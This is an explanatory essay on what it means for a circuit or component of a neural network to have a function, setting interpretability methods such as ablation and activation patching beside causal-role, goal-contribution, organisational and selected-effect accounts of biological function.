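# What It Means for a Circuit or Model Component to Have a Function

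## What does it mean to say what a circuit does?

Mechanistic interpretability explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computations inside them. Many of its findings are claims about function, such as that one part of a network "detects curves" or another "copies names". Biologists make the same kind of claim when they write that the heart pumps blood, and philosophers of biology have argued for more than half a century about what makes such claims true. Someone who says that part of a network copies names may mean that it turns certain numbers into certain others, that it copied names in the sentences under study, that its copying helps the network finish a sentence correctly, or that copying names is what it is there for. Good evidence for one of these claims can be no evidence for another.

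### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. In a language model, text goes in as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each token becomes a list of numbers, and layers of arithmetic turn those lists into new ones. The result is a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The fixed numbers in the arithmetic are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers by adjusting them over many examples until the predictions improve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people therefore choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

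A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and they change with every input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compares the parameters to a compiled computer program and the activations to the program's variables. An interpretability researcher is then like someone who has the running program but not its source code or variable names, and has to work out what each variable stands for.

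A neuron is a small unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum to produce one number. Early work tried to give single neurons a meaning, but this often fails because many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activation that go with a recognisable concept, such as the colour red. A feature is often a direction in the space of all possible activations. Olah admits that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a "car detector", and Olah wants a definition that distinguishes the two. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and causally affect its expression, so calling something a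 feature by their definition is already a claim about what it does.

Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The MLP is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position it can draw on (it "attends" to those with large weights). It then takes a weighted mix of what the stream holds at those positions, transforms the mix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Since the outputs add up, researchers can ask how much any one head contributed.

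A component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in activation space. A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers claim together produce a particular behaviour. A list of heads and connections therefore counts as a circuit only once someone has specified which behaviour they are supposed to produce.

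### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers interfere with components to find out which ones matter for a behaviour. Ablation removes a component's activity and lets the rest of the calculation run. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a collection of texts. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of activity. Zero ablation had also given them noisy results.

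Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's activations with the saved ones, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every component shows where the model processes the landmark.

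Ablation would give a less precise map, because it disturbs all the information in the activations at once, including that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. With patching, the experimenter chooses what to vary. If the saved activations come from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure finds the components that track the language of the prompt.

Barez and colleagues write the effect of such an intervention as a difference:

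effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the component's activations replaced)

Here M is some measure of performance, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A large effect means that the behaviour depends on the component, but it doesn't show what the component does. Unplugging a radio stops the music, for example, but the plug only supplies power. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, where changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the job the part performs. They note that the same effect can fit several accounts of that job.

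### Four meanings of "its function is"

Biologists use the word "function" in several senses. Wouters, in *Four notions of biological function* (2002), distinguishes four: what an item does by itself, what it contributes to a complex activity or capacity of the organism, the value to the organism of having the item one way rather than another, and how a trait came to have its present place in the population. A slightly different division works better for networks. It adds the mathematical sense and treats present value and past selection as two possible grounds for saying that a component has a purpose.

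The heart's input-output mapping would give the amount of blood that leaves at each filling volume and rate of beating. This is a function in the mathematician's sense, a rule that fixes an output for every input. The heart's activity is what an observer could record, including the muscle's contractions and relaxations and the thumping sound. An observer can identify the heart's contribution only after choosing a larger capacity to explain. If that is the body's capacity to deliver oxygen and nutrients to its tissues, the heart contributes by pumping blood. Saying that the heart is *for* pumping blood attributes a purpose to it, which doesn't require supposing that anybody intended it.

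The same four readings apply to an attention head. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found three heads that directly raise the score of the right name and called them name movers.

As a mapping, a name mover head is a formula with fixed weights. It takes the residual stream at every position so far and outputs a vector to add at the current position. It does this for any text, including text with no names.

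On the test sentences, the name movers at the last position attended mostly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59. The more strongly they attended to a name, the more they raised its score (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). Wang and colleagues then calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to one name. In more than 95% of 1,000 samples, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names and can do so in more than one sentence.

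A name mover is one of 26 heads that contribute to the model's ability to finish such sentences. It copies "Mary" because other heads turn its attention away from the repeated "John". None of these measurements shows whether it is *for* copying names, for finishing sentences of this kind, or for anything at all.

A description of a component can be incomplete even if it leaves purpose aside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an account of a component's functional role may describe what causes it to activate or what happens afterward, and preferably describes both. For example, "curve detector" describes what activates a neuron, while "name mover" mainly describes a component's effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) borrows terms from neuroscience for this distinction, calling a unit's sensitivity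 to input its receptive field and its effect on output its projective field. It criticizes most interpretability methods for examining only the receptive field.

The heart's sound is the plainest example of an activity that is not a purpose. The heart thumps as regularly as it pumps, and doctors make good use of the sound, but it is a by-product and not what the heart is for. A part can also keep its purpose when the activity stops. A heart in cardiac arrest pumps nothing, so pumping is no longer its activity or its contribution, but it is still for pumping, which is why a doctor can say that it has failed. The philosopher Justin Garson, following Karen Neander, calls the sense that allows for by-products and malfunctions "proper function" and the sense that allows for neither "minimal function". If an accident crushes a kneecap so that the knee no longer extends, the kneecap has not malfunctioned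 in the minimal sense, because it is just an altered bone that now permits a different set of activities.

Wang and colleagues found two heads that copy names with the sign reversed, which lowers the score of the right answer. The heads' activity and their effect on the task are clear, but the researchers only speculate that their purpose is to help the model hedge and so avoid confident mistakes. A model's success at an input-output function also does not show how the model carries it out, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) grants, although the paper argues that studies of behaviour can do much to guide the search for mechanisms.

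The choice between readings affects what researchers can conclude about untested inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching experiments support no conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts used in them. Testing more prompts helps only so much because, as Olah points out, the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A claim about purpose supports predictions beyond the tested prompts. If a head is for copying names, a researcher can expect it to copy unfamiliar names, in contracts as well as in sentences about shops, and can treat an exception as a failure that needs explaining. A researcher who knows only that the head copied names in the test sentences, which were built from 15 templates, has no basis for that expectation.

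The expectation may be wrong or too narrow. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a sign-reversed head that matters a great deal in the Mary-and-John task and has a similar but weaker role in a task about the colours of objects. Describing that head as "for suppressing names" would have been a poor guide to its behaviour. But anyone who wants assurance about how a model will behave in new situations needs some claim that extends beyond the tested cases, and Barez and colleagues list such safety guarantees among the reasons for studying mechanisms.

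### Four tests for an account of function

An account of function is a theory of what makes a statement like "the function of this part is X" true. Some theories base function on what the part now contributes to a larger system, others on the history that put it there, and others on the goals it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised in February 2026) sets out three standard demands on such theories, though not every philosopher accepts them. A fourth comes from an old complaint that no observation could test claims about purpose.

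An account of function should separate functions from by-products. *Rethinking Biological Functions* observes that noses hold up glasses and that neurons give off heat while they transmit signals, but these effects are not their functions. By-products are common in networks too. A head that raises the score of "Mary" will usually shift the scores of thousands of other tokens slightly, and an account should explain why those shifts are not also the head's function.

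An account of function should allow for malfunction, where a part has a function but fails to perform it. Otherwise, a name mover that copies "John" when "Mary" was right has made no error and has only done something different. This demand is the most disputed of the four. Robert Cummins, the philosopher best known for tying function to a part's contribution, rejects it. On his view, a heart that has a hole in its dividing wall and is too weak to keep blood circulating does not have the function of circulating blood.

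A claim about what a part does may be meant to explain why the part is there. Garson notes that biologists who say a zebra's stripes deter biting flies often mean to explain why zebras have stripes. The parallel claim about an attention head would be that training produced or kept it because it copies names. Ablating the head in the trained model cannot establish this, since the result would be the same however the head arose.

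One test of a theory of function is whether experiments can discover the functions it describes. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood through the body, without a theory of natural selection, so at least some functions can be discovered without knowing a part's origins. Lindsay (2023), however, reports in *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists have struggled to infer function from the structure of neural circuits alone, and that they do not all mean the same thing by "function". The experimental test is in tension with the demand that a theory explain why the part is there. A theory that defines function by a part's history can meet that demand, but it requires facts about the past that experiments on the part today may not reveal. If function is instead the part's present contribution,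 ablation and patching provide direct evidence of it, but the part's origin remains unexplained.

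## Is a function what a part contributes to the whole?

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a part's function is its contribution to something that a larger system can do. He rejected the assumption, held by most philosophers who wrote about function in the early 1970s, that a part's function explains why the part is there. A biologist who sees that a plant photosynthesises can infer that it contains chlorophyll, but the photosynthesis doesn't explain how the chlorophyll got there. Similarly, anyone can work out a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. What chlorophyll does instead helps to explain how the plant can photosynthesise.

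### Analysing a capacity

An analysis begins with a capacity of the larger system, such as an assembly line's capacity to turn out a finished product. The investigator breaks this capacity down into simpler ones and shows how exercising them in a particular order produces the finished product. For example, one worker drills holes and a machine further along fits the bolts. Both can do other things, but their functions on the line are the capacities that the explanation relies on. A worker's skill at painting is irrelevant to how the line makes bare steel frames, but painting may be that worker's function when the line makes coloured ones.

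Cummins turns this into a definition. Part x has the function of φ-ing in system s, relative to an analysis A of how s can ψ, if and only if:

1. x can φ in s, and
2. A adequately explains how s can ψ, and does so partly by citing x's capacity to φ.

The Greek letters stand for activities. If x is the heart and s is the circulatory system, φ is pumping and ψ is carrying oxygen, food and wastes around the body. An investigator can then take the heart's pumping as the next capacity to explain, and continue to smaller parts until general physical laws are enough to explain what the parts do.

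The definition mentions no benefit, designer or history. Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, single it out for giving no role to purposes or goals, past or present. Cummins argues that even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive as a species, biologists would still say that pigeons' wings function to let them fly, because flight would still need explaining.

A part can have a function without being indispensable. A person who loses the left kidney can still clear wastes from the blood, but clearing wastes was that kidney's function before it was lost. Similarly, if ablating a component leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, that doesn't show that the component had no causal-role function, since another component may have taken over.

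### Placing the part in a mechanism

Cummins allows an analysis to take the form of a flow chart. Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, finds this too loose and asks for a mechanism, meaning physical parts whose activities, arranged in space and time, regularly bring about some change. He contrasts the circulatory system with a glass of gin, whose volume remains the sum of its parts' volumes even when stirred. A kidney can't take the heart's place, and rearranging the blood vessels would usually stop the circulation. Assigning a part a role means saying how it fits into such an organisation, so many kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Investigators can check whether the part has the right location, size and connections, and whether it acts at the right time and fast enough. They can also remove it, move it or swap it for another.

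Craver describes the heart from three perspectives. Considered by itself, it contracts. Considered as part of a larger mechanism, it expels blood, circulates it, or distributes oxygen and calories, depending on how much of its surroundings the description includes. Considered in terms of its own parts, its contraction is made up of organised muscle contractions. A mechanic can know that spark plugs make sparks without knowing what the sparks do for the engine. Craver points out that Cummins's wording leaves unclear whether "function" means the sparking or its place in the engine, and he wants a complete description to cover both.

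To describe a name mover head completely, we would likewise have to say that it copies names and that this supplies the missing name in the sentence. The head could still copy names in texts where doing so doesn't supply a missing name.

### Are causal roles too easy to have?

A full analysis of how doctors diagnose heart disease has to include the heart's capacity to make noise. Relative to that analysis, making noise is a function of the heart and not a by-product. Harmful effects can also count as functions. Piccinini's *Function Drives Structural Development* gives the example of a skin graft, after which newly connected vessels can push blood pressure too high until the body corrects it. In an analysis of how the tissue comes to have such high pressure, raising the pressure would be a function of the vessels.

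Cummins replies that not every true analysis is worth giving. He imagines one for the "circulatory noise" that all mammals make. Each part of the circulatory system contributes its own sound, and the heartbeat explains why the whole noise throbs and why its tempo varies. This analysis is true, but it gives no reason to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly. An analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain, when they differ from it in kind, and when the organisation that connects them is complex. Explaining how units that only store ones and zeros can together solve logic problems meets all three conditions far better than explaining a noise by smaller noises. Because these conditions come in degrees, it can be more or less appropriate to talk about functions, which Cummins concedes "may be philosophically disappointing".

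The conditions rule out the trivial cases but not the troublesome ones. The heart's noise still meets them as a contribution to diagnosis, because diagnosis needs a heart, a stethoscope and a trained listener, and making a noise is both simpler than diagnosing a disease and quite unlike it. The mechanisms of many diseases would also meet the conditions. Craver adds that the conditions describe symptoms of an interesting analysis but don't explain what makes it interesting.

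Craver responds by accepting that interests help to determine functions. He argues that the idea that the heart is for making noise stops seeming absurd once someone thinks of a mechanism in which the noise matters, such as diagnosis or perhaps the development of hearing in a fetus. Hardening of the arteries has a mechanism too, and medical researchers have good reason to describe the roles of its parts. Accepting this may commit Craver to more than he intends. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions depend on a perspective, the levels of a mechanism do too, so he cannot treat the levels as simply real.

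But while a researcher's interests determine which capacity to explain, they don't determine which parts contribute to it. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, analyses a function statement as a relation between a part, an activity, a type of system and a goal state. If a researcher chooses to explain circulation, the heart's sound contributes nothing to it, whatever the researcher wants. Claims about causal roles can therefore be as objective as other causal claims, as long as they specify the capacity under analysis, which "This head's function is to copy names" does not.

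Malfunction is the harder problem because, under the first clause of the definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it. A heart that cannot pump therefore does not have the function of pumping. Cummins acknowledges that people say a safety device's function is to prevent accidents even when the device is useless. He attributes this to the designer's intentions, which he sets aside because brains and organisms have no designer.

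Craver derives a broken part's function from its type. A diseased kidney is still recognisable by its position, blood vessels, tissue and shape. Kidneys generally filter blood, so a kidney that doesn't is failing to perform its function. This approach works if there are many similar parts to compare and a way to identify them without referring to their function. But Craver allows the standard to be how the system generally works, how it preferably works, or how it works in whatever mechanism the investigator wants to understand, healthy or diseased. The investigator's interests then also affect what counts as failure. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate do use a notion of normal, proper function, and that Cummins's original definition does not capture it.

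### Contribution to a goal

A more direct way to get a norm is to restrict which capacities count. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, in *Wright on functions* (1976), tied a part's function to what it contributes to the organism's goals. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, explain that accounts of this kind took their idea of a goal from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. On this view, a system has a goal if it compensates for whatever pushes it away from some state. Organisms do this to stay alive, and the heart helps by pumping blood.

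Mossio and colleagues repeat the philosopher Mark Bedau's objection that the cybernetic test also fits physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. For example, a marble in a bowl always rolls back to the bottom, but it has no goal.

Cummins had already raised a deeper problem for any account that picks out a favoured outcome in advance. Suppose a function is whatever helps an organism preserve its species. If preserving the species is itself a function of the organism, the account is circular. If it isn't, the account identifies which effects biologists call functions without explaining why those effects count as functions.

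A later version of the account, which Gualtiero Piccinini developed with Justin Garson and Corey Maley, responds by limiting the goals to those that populations of organisms must pursue to go on existing. *Rethinking Biological Functions* lists survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A function is then a regular contribution to such a goal by parts of a given type. This is a better answer than Boorse's because the goals come from what living things need, not from a test that marbles can pass. But Piccinini's chapter *Functional Mechanisms* (2020) also allows any other goals that organisms pursue. Doctors regularly rely on heart sounds in pursuing their goals, so making these sounds, a by-product of pumping, may again count as a function of the heart.

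The word "regular" excludes lucky accidents. If a headache sends someone out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys the office, the headache has saved a life, but headaches don't regularly do that. Regularity also supplies a standard for malfunction. A weak heart malfunctions because, unlike hearts in general, it doesn't pump at the rate the organism needs.

Piccinini (2021), in *Teleological Functions*, admits that his earlier version of that standard could not handle an example from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little to the organism's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini's solution considers what else the body needs. Exercise diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, so the stomach stops in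 favour of a more urgent function that draws on the same limited supply. Poison involves no such trade-off. This separates the two cases, but applying it requires knowing which functions compete for a resource and which is more urgent.

In *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, Rubner (2023) argues that this version still fails to separate functions from accidental benefits. He defines a function as a typical way in which parts of a type contribute to a goal in given circumstances. For example, a polar bear's fur contributes by reducing heat loss in the Arctic, but wouldn't contribute that way in the tropics. He also allows different branches of biology to start from different goals, so a part can have several functions. Scientists choose which goal to investigate, but in his view they don't decide what the system's goals are.

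### Parts that maintain what maintains them

A candle flame keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, and so sustains the reactions that produce it. Mossio and colleagues call this organisational closure, and they use it to explain where norms come from without appealing to an observer or to evolution. In their account, the norms come from the system's need to act in certain ways to continue existing.

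They don't think that the parts of a flame have functions, because the chemicals in it all contribute to a single effect. A living cell, by contrast, makes distinct structures that help to maintain it in different ways. Its membrane keeps up the right concentrations of chemicals inside, while its DNA serves as a template for proteins that the cell must constantly replace. On the organisational account, a type of part T has a function in a system S if and only if:

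1. T contributes to maintaining the organisation of S,
2. the organisation of S helps to produce and maintain T, and
3. S produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen helps to maintain the body, but the body doesn't produce it, so Mossio and colleagues class it as useful but not functional. A heart malfunctions if the body still maintains it but it no longer does its part in maintaining the body. A part doesn't have to be vital to have a function. People can live without sight, but the eyes have a function because losing sight forces people to find food and get around in other ways.

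The account also offers an explanation of why the heart is there. If the heart didn't pump, the body would die, and the heart with it. This is a better explanation of why a heart persists than of how animals came to have hearts, which selected-effect accounts explain by past selection.

Mossio and colleagues allow that heart sounds may have a secondary function where medicine helps keep people alive, just as noses may have the secondary function of holding up glasses. Pumping is the heart's primary function because it belongs to the more basic form of self-maintenance. Their account therefore ranks the two effects, whereas the goal-contribution account is meant to exclude heart sounds.

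Reproduction is the most awkward case. Reproductive organs do not help to maintain the individual that has them, and in some species of salmon, reproducing kills the individual. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function for the individual. They suggest that the relevant system is larger, such as the succession of generations, which individuals help to maintain and which produces new individuals in turn. In 2009 they admitted that they had no worked-out theory of such systems. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) set out to develop one. The move is reasonable, but it makes the choice of system matter again, and the account was attractive partly because it avoided an arbitrary choice of that kind.

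Garson makes the opposite objection, that closure is too common, since many simple systems that nobody would call alive seem to have it. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* replies that critics are wrong to judge the theory as a definition, and that it is better understood as a model that aims at generality. A model can be useful even if it gets some borderline cases wrong, but anyone who wants to use the theory to decide whether a particular part has a function needs it to get those cases right.

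### A thermostat with an indicator light

In a simple thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on a heater. Suppose the switch also lights a small bulb so people can see when the heater is on. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby suggests that thermostats are arguably goal-directed systems and that the strip's function is to gauge temperature. The accounts differ more about the bulb, and even more about a strip that has rusted stiff.

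| Account | Working strip | Bulb | Rusted strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Gauges temperature, in an analysis of how the room stays warm | Signals, but only in an analysis of how people know the heater is on | No function of gauging, unless strips of its type supply the standard |
| Contribution to the thermostat's own goal | Gauges temperature | None | Unclear, because the device no longer regulates anything |
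| Contribution to people's goals | Gauges temperature | Signals, if people regularly use it | Malfunctions |
| Organisational | None | None | None |

Unscrewing the bulb leaves the room just as warm, so the bulb has no function in an analysis of temperature control. It does have a function in an analysis of how people can tell that the heater is on. So does the strip, because it makes the light depend on the temperature. An analysis of the device's electricity use would be no better than the analysis of the gin, because the total is the sum of what the parts use.

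The two goal-contribution accounts differ over whose goal counts. If the thermostat itself has the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, the light contributes nothing to that goal. If only organisms have goals, as in Piccinini's version, the device serves the people in the room, who may want both warmth and the information the light gives. The light would then lose its function if people generally stopped paying attention to such lights, even if the wiring stayed the same.

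On the organisational account, neither part has a function, because the thermostat doesn't produce or repair its own strip or bulb. Mossio and colleagues expect their approach to extend to artefacts but leave that for later work. Someone could try treating the household and its thermostat as one self-maintaining system, as Mossio and colleagues do with patients and medicine, but would have to show that the household depends on the thermostat and keeps it in repair.

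Now suppose that the bulb, by accident, sits close enough to the strip to warm it slightly, so that the heater switches off a little early and the room doesn't overheat. An accurate explanation of how the room stays at a steady temperature now has to include the bulb's warmth, and that warmth regularly adds to people's comfort. Warming the strip is therefore a function of the bulb on the causal-role account and on both goal-contribution accounts, even though people installed the bulb only as a signal, which would be its deployment function. The same would be true on these accounts if an engineer had put the bulb there for its warmth.

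## Does a part's function depend on its history?

The bulb that warms the thermostat's strip by accident and the bulb that an engineer put there for its warmth do the same thing today, and differ only in how they came to be there. Larry Wright based an account of function on that difference in his 1973 paper *Functions*. For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. The engineer's bulb is there because it warms the strip, while the other is there for its light, and people would have installed it even if it gave off no heat. Wright meant the formula to cover organs too, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood.

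Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. Boorse replied in 1976 with the example of a scientist who notices poisonous gas leaking from a hose and passes out before mending it. The leak continues because it has knocked out the scientist, and the scientist is unconscious because of the leak, so by Wright's formula the leak's function is to knock out the scientist. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, warn that a thing can exist because it produces an effect without existing in order to produce it. Like most philosophers who have developed Wright's idea, they also require a process of selection.

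### Selected effects

Ruth Millikan worked out a detailed version of this view in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. As Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, Millikan ties functions to copying. B is a copy of A in some respect if B resembles A because of A, so that a different A would have led to a different B. A photocopied page is a copy in this sense, but a child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because a parent who had lost their left arm in childhood would still have two-armed children. Genes are copies, however, and hearts and arms belong to lineages because copied genes produce them in each generation.

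Copying alone doesn't give a thing a purpose. The earth's position and speed at one point in its orbit fix where it will be a year later, so each year copies the last in Millikan's sense, and nobody thinks the orbit is for anything. Millikan therefore adds selection. Put simply, a part with a certain character C has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. some of the part's ancestors did F,
2. C helped to cause them to do F, so that F went with C more often than with the alternatives to C, and
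3. this connection between C and F helps to explain why the part exists.

For the heart, C is a certain structure and F is pumping blood. Hearts with that structure pumped blood more often than hearts built differently, so the genes for the structure spread.

Karen Neander's 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is narrower and applies to physiology. On her definition, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, through their own offspring or through relatives, and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the item. Both definitions describe selected-effect functions.

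These definitions allow for malfunction. A heart's history determines its function, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function, so a heart that has never pumped can still have the function of pumping. The standard for working properly comes from this history, not from what is normal now. If an epidemic blinded everyone, everyone's eyes would be malfunctioning, which is hard to explain if the standard is how most eyes currently work. The standard also doesn't imply that a working part is a good thing. González de Prado and Saborido note that a murder can be successful as a murder, and they claim only this limited kind of success for selected parts.

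On the selected-effect account, by-products are not functions, because a trait can spread without being the reason for the spread. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a toy that sorts balls by letting small ones fall through holes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Sober would say there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness. Similarly, ancestral hearts made sounds as they pumped, but an animal with a silent heart would have left as many descendants. Doctors began using heart sounds for diagnosis too recently to change that. Heart sounds therefore have no selected-effect function, though they were a problem for accounts based on present contributions.

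The same applies to hitchhiking traits, such as a "silent" mutation, which changes a gene's DNA without changing the protein it makes and can spread because the gene around it is useful. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) object that selected-effect theories can't separate functional traits from hitchhikers such as silent mutations and the red colour of heart muscle. But they restrict the objection to versions that require only that a trait was passed on, and Millikan's second and third conditions already exclude both the mutation and the colour. When two effects always occurred together, it may still be very hard to find out which one caused the spread.

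Selection also explains less than people often suppose. It helps explain why stripes occur among zebras at all, but Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, doubts that it can explain why a particular zebra has them, which depends on that zebra's inheritance and development. A trait with a function need not be common. About 1% of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, and selection can keep such a form rare while its unusual features have functions.

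### Wings that no longer fly

Penguins' flippers and emus' wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight. If any past selection for an effect were enough to make it a trait's function, every penguin and emu would have malfunctioning wings. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function is an effect that explains why selection has recently kept the trait. Paul Griffiths had already suggested that the recent period should be long enough for a useless trait to have started to degenerate. Ostriches now use their wings for balance and display, and those uses can be the wings' functions if selection has kept or reshaped the wings for them.

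Schwartz objects to the restriction in *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function*. Selection needs variation to work on, and a trait may have persisted lately because no variants arose, or because selection favoured it for something else. Godfrey-Smith's account would then imply that the trait has no function, when it plainly has one. Schwartz instead requires that selection favoured the trait for an effect at some point, perhaps long ago, and that the effect has remained useful. This handles both the penguin case and the trait that has stopped varying, but it reintroduces present or recent benefit, which selection was supposed to make unnecessary.

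Human wisdom teeth show how much a judgment about function can depend on facts that are hard to get. Selection almost certainly favoured third molars for tens of millions of years, but in about a quarter of people they can come in crooked or get stuck in the jaw. García-Valdecasas and Deacon ask whether healthy, stuck and undeveloped wisdom teeth all have the same proper function. On Godfrey-Smith's account, the answer depends on whether chewing with them has affected reproduction in recent human history, which we can't learn by examining a tooth.

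### Selection during a lifetime

A connection between two neurons doesn't reproduce, but learning can preserve it because of what it does. Garson thinks this is enough to give it a function. His generalised account defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others because of what they do.

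Garson's main example is an octopus with a neuron that fires when the octopus sees a crab. The neuron has two initially equal synapses, or connections, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab pinches it, and the pain weakens the attack synapse. From then on, the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. The retreat synapse has outlasted the attack synapse because it causes retreat, so causing retreat is its function. If the crab had been easy prey, the attack synapse would have outlasted the retreat synapse. If the retreat synapse later fails when a crab appears, it malfunctions, even though the octopus's ancestors may never have met that kind of crab.

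The argument for the extended theory is that it does everything the older one did. It explains that the synapse is there because it causes retreat. It also distinguishes this function from the synapse's side effects and allows the synapse to fail at it. Garson concludes that requiring reproduction is arbitrary. If he is right, selected-effect functions can arise in anything shaped by a suitable process of trial and error. Training a neural network may or may not be such a process.

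But hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, and resisting erosion isn't the function of hardness. Garson first replied that selection takes place in a population, whose members affect one another's chances, whereas one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, and critics proposed rocks in a landslide and in a rock tumbler, where every rock can hit many others. His 2024 definition requires the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect each other's chances *by using shared resources*. This includes two mice competing for one food pellet but excludes rocks in a tumbler.

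The revised definition deals with the rocks, but it makes the octopus less straightforward. Garson describes the pain system as weakening the attack synapse directly, and doesn't mention any resource that both synapses draw on. Real synapses may well compete for growth factors or space, but under the revised definition someone has to show that they do before calling the survivor's effect a function. Dussault (2026), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*, objects to the requirement that members be of the same type. Different species also compete for the same food, and Dussault argues that Garson can exclude them only by an arbitrary choice of types. He would limit functions to cases of "selection for service". That seems closer to what distinguishes the synapse from the rock, since the synapse lasts because of something it does for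 the octopus.

Millikan's theory can also give the synapse a function through what she calls derived functions. A chameleon's pigment system has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a surface of a colour that none of its ancestors ever sat on, the system has the function of producing that colour. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, extends this to learning: if a mechanism evolved to produce whatever the situation calls for, its products can have new functions without having been selected themselves. On this view, the octopus's synapse would inherit its function from a learning mechanism that evolved to steer animals away from harm.

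The two routes can give the same part conflicting functions. Garson accepts that the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex and then acquired, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine at their expense. Harriet Fagerberg treats such conflicts as an objection to his theory. Garson replies that the older theory has them too, because selection can favour a trait in individuals and oppose it in groups, as may happen with sexual aggression in water striders.

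### A heart with no past

In 1987, Donald Davidson introduced "Swampman", an exact duplicate of a living man formed by pure coincidence when particles collide in a swamp. Versions of the case are older. Swampman's heart pumps blood just as the original's does, but it isn't the product of any kind of selection. On a selected-effect account, pumping is therefore not its function, and it wouldn't be malfunctioning if it stopped, which most people find hard to believe.

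Neander responds that nothing so intricate occurs in nature without a history of selection, so people have learned to infer a function from how a thing looks, and this habit misleads them in a seemingly impossible case like Swampman. Millikan responds that the theory is an account of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H2O, rather than of what people have in mind when they talk about functions. In 1700 it was natural to think that water could be something other than H2O, but this was false. The comparison also explains how William Harvey could recognise what hearts are for without knowing about selection, much as people could recognise water without knowing chemistry. David Papineau, who uses selection to explain how thoughts can be about things, replies that his theory concerns thoughts in the actual world, where there is no Swampman. A defender of selected-effect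 functions could say the same about hearts.

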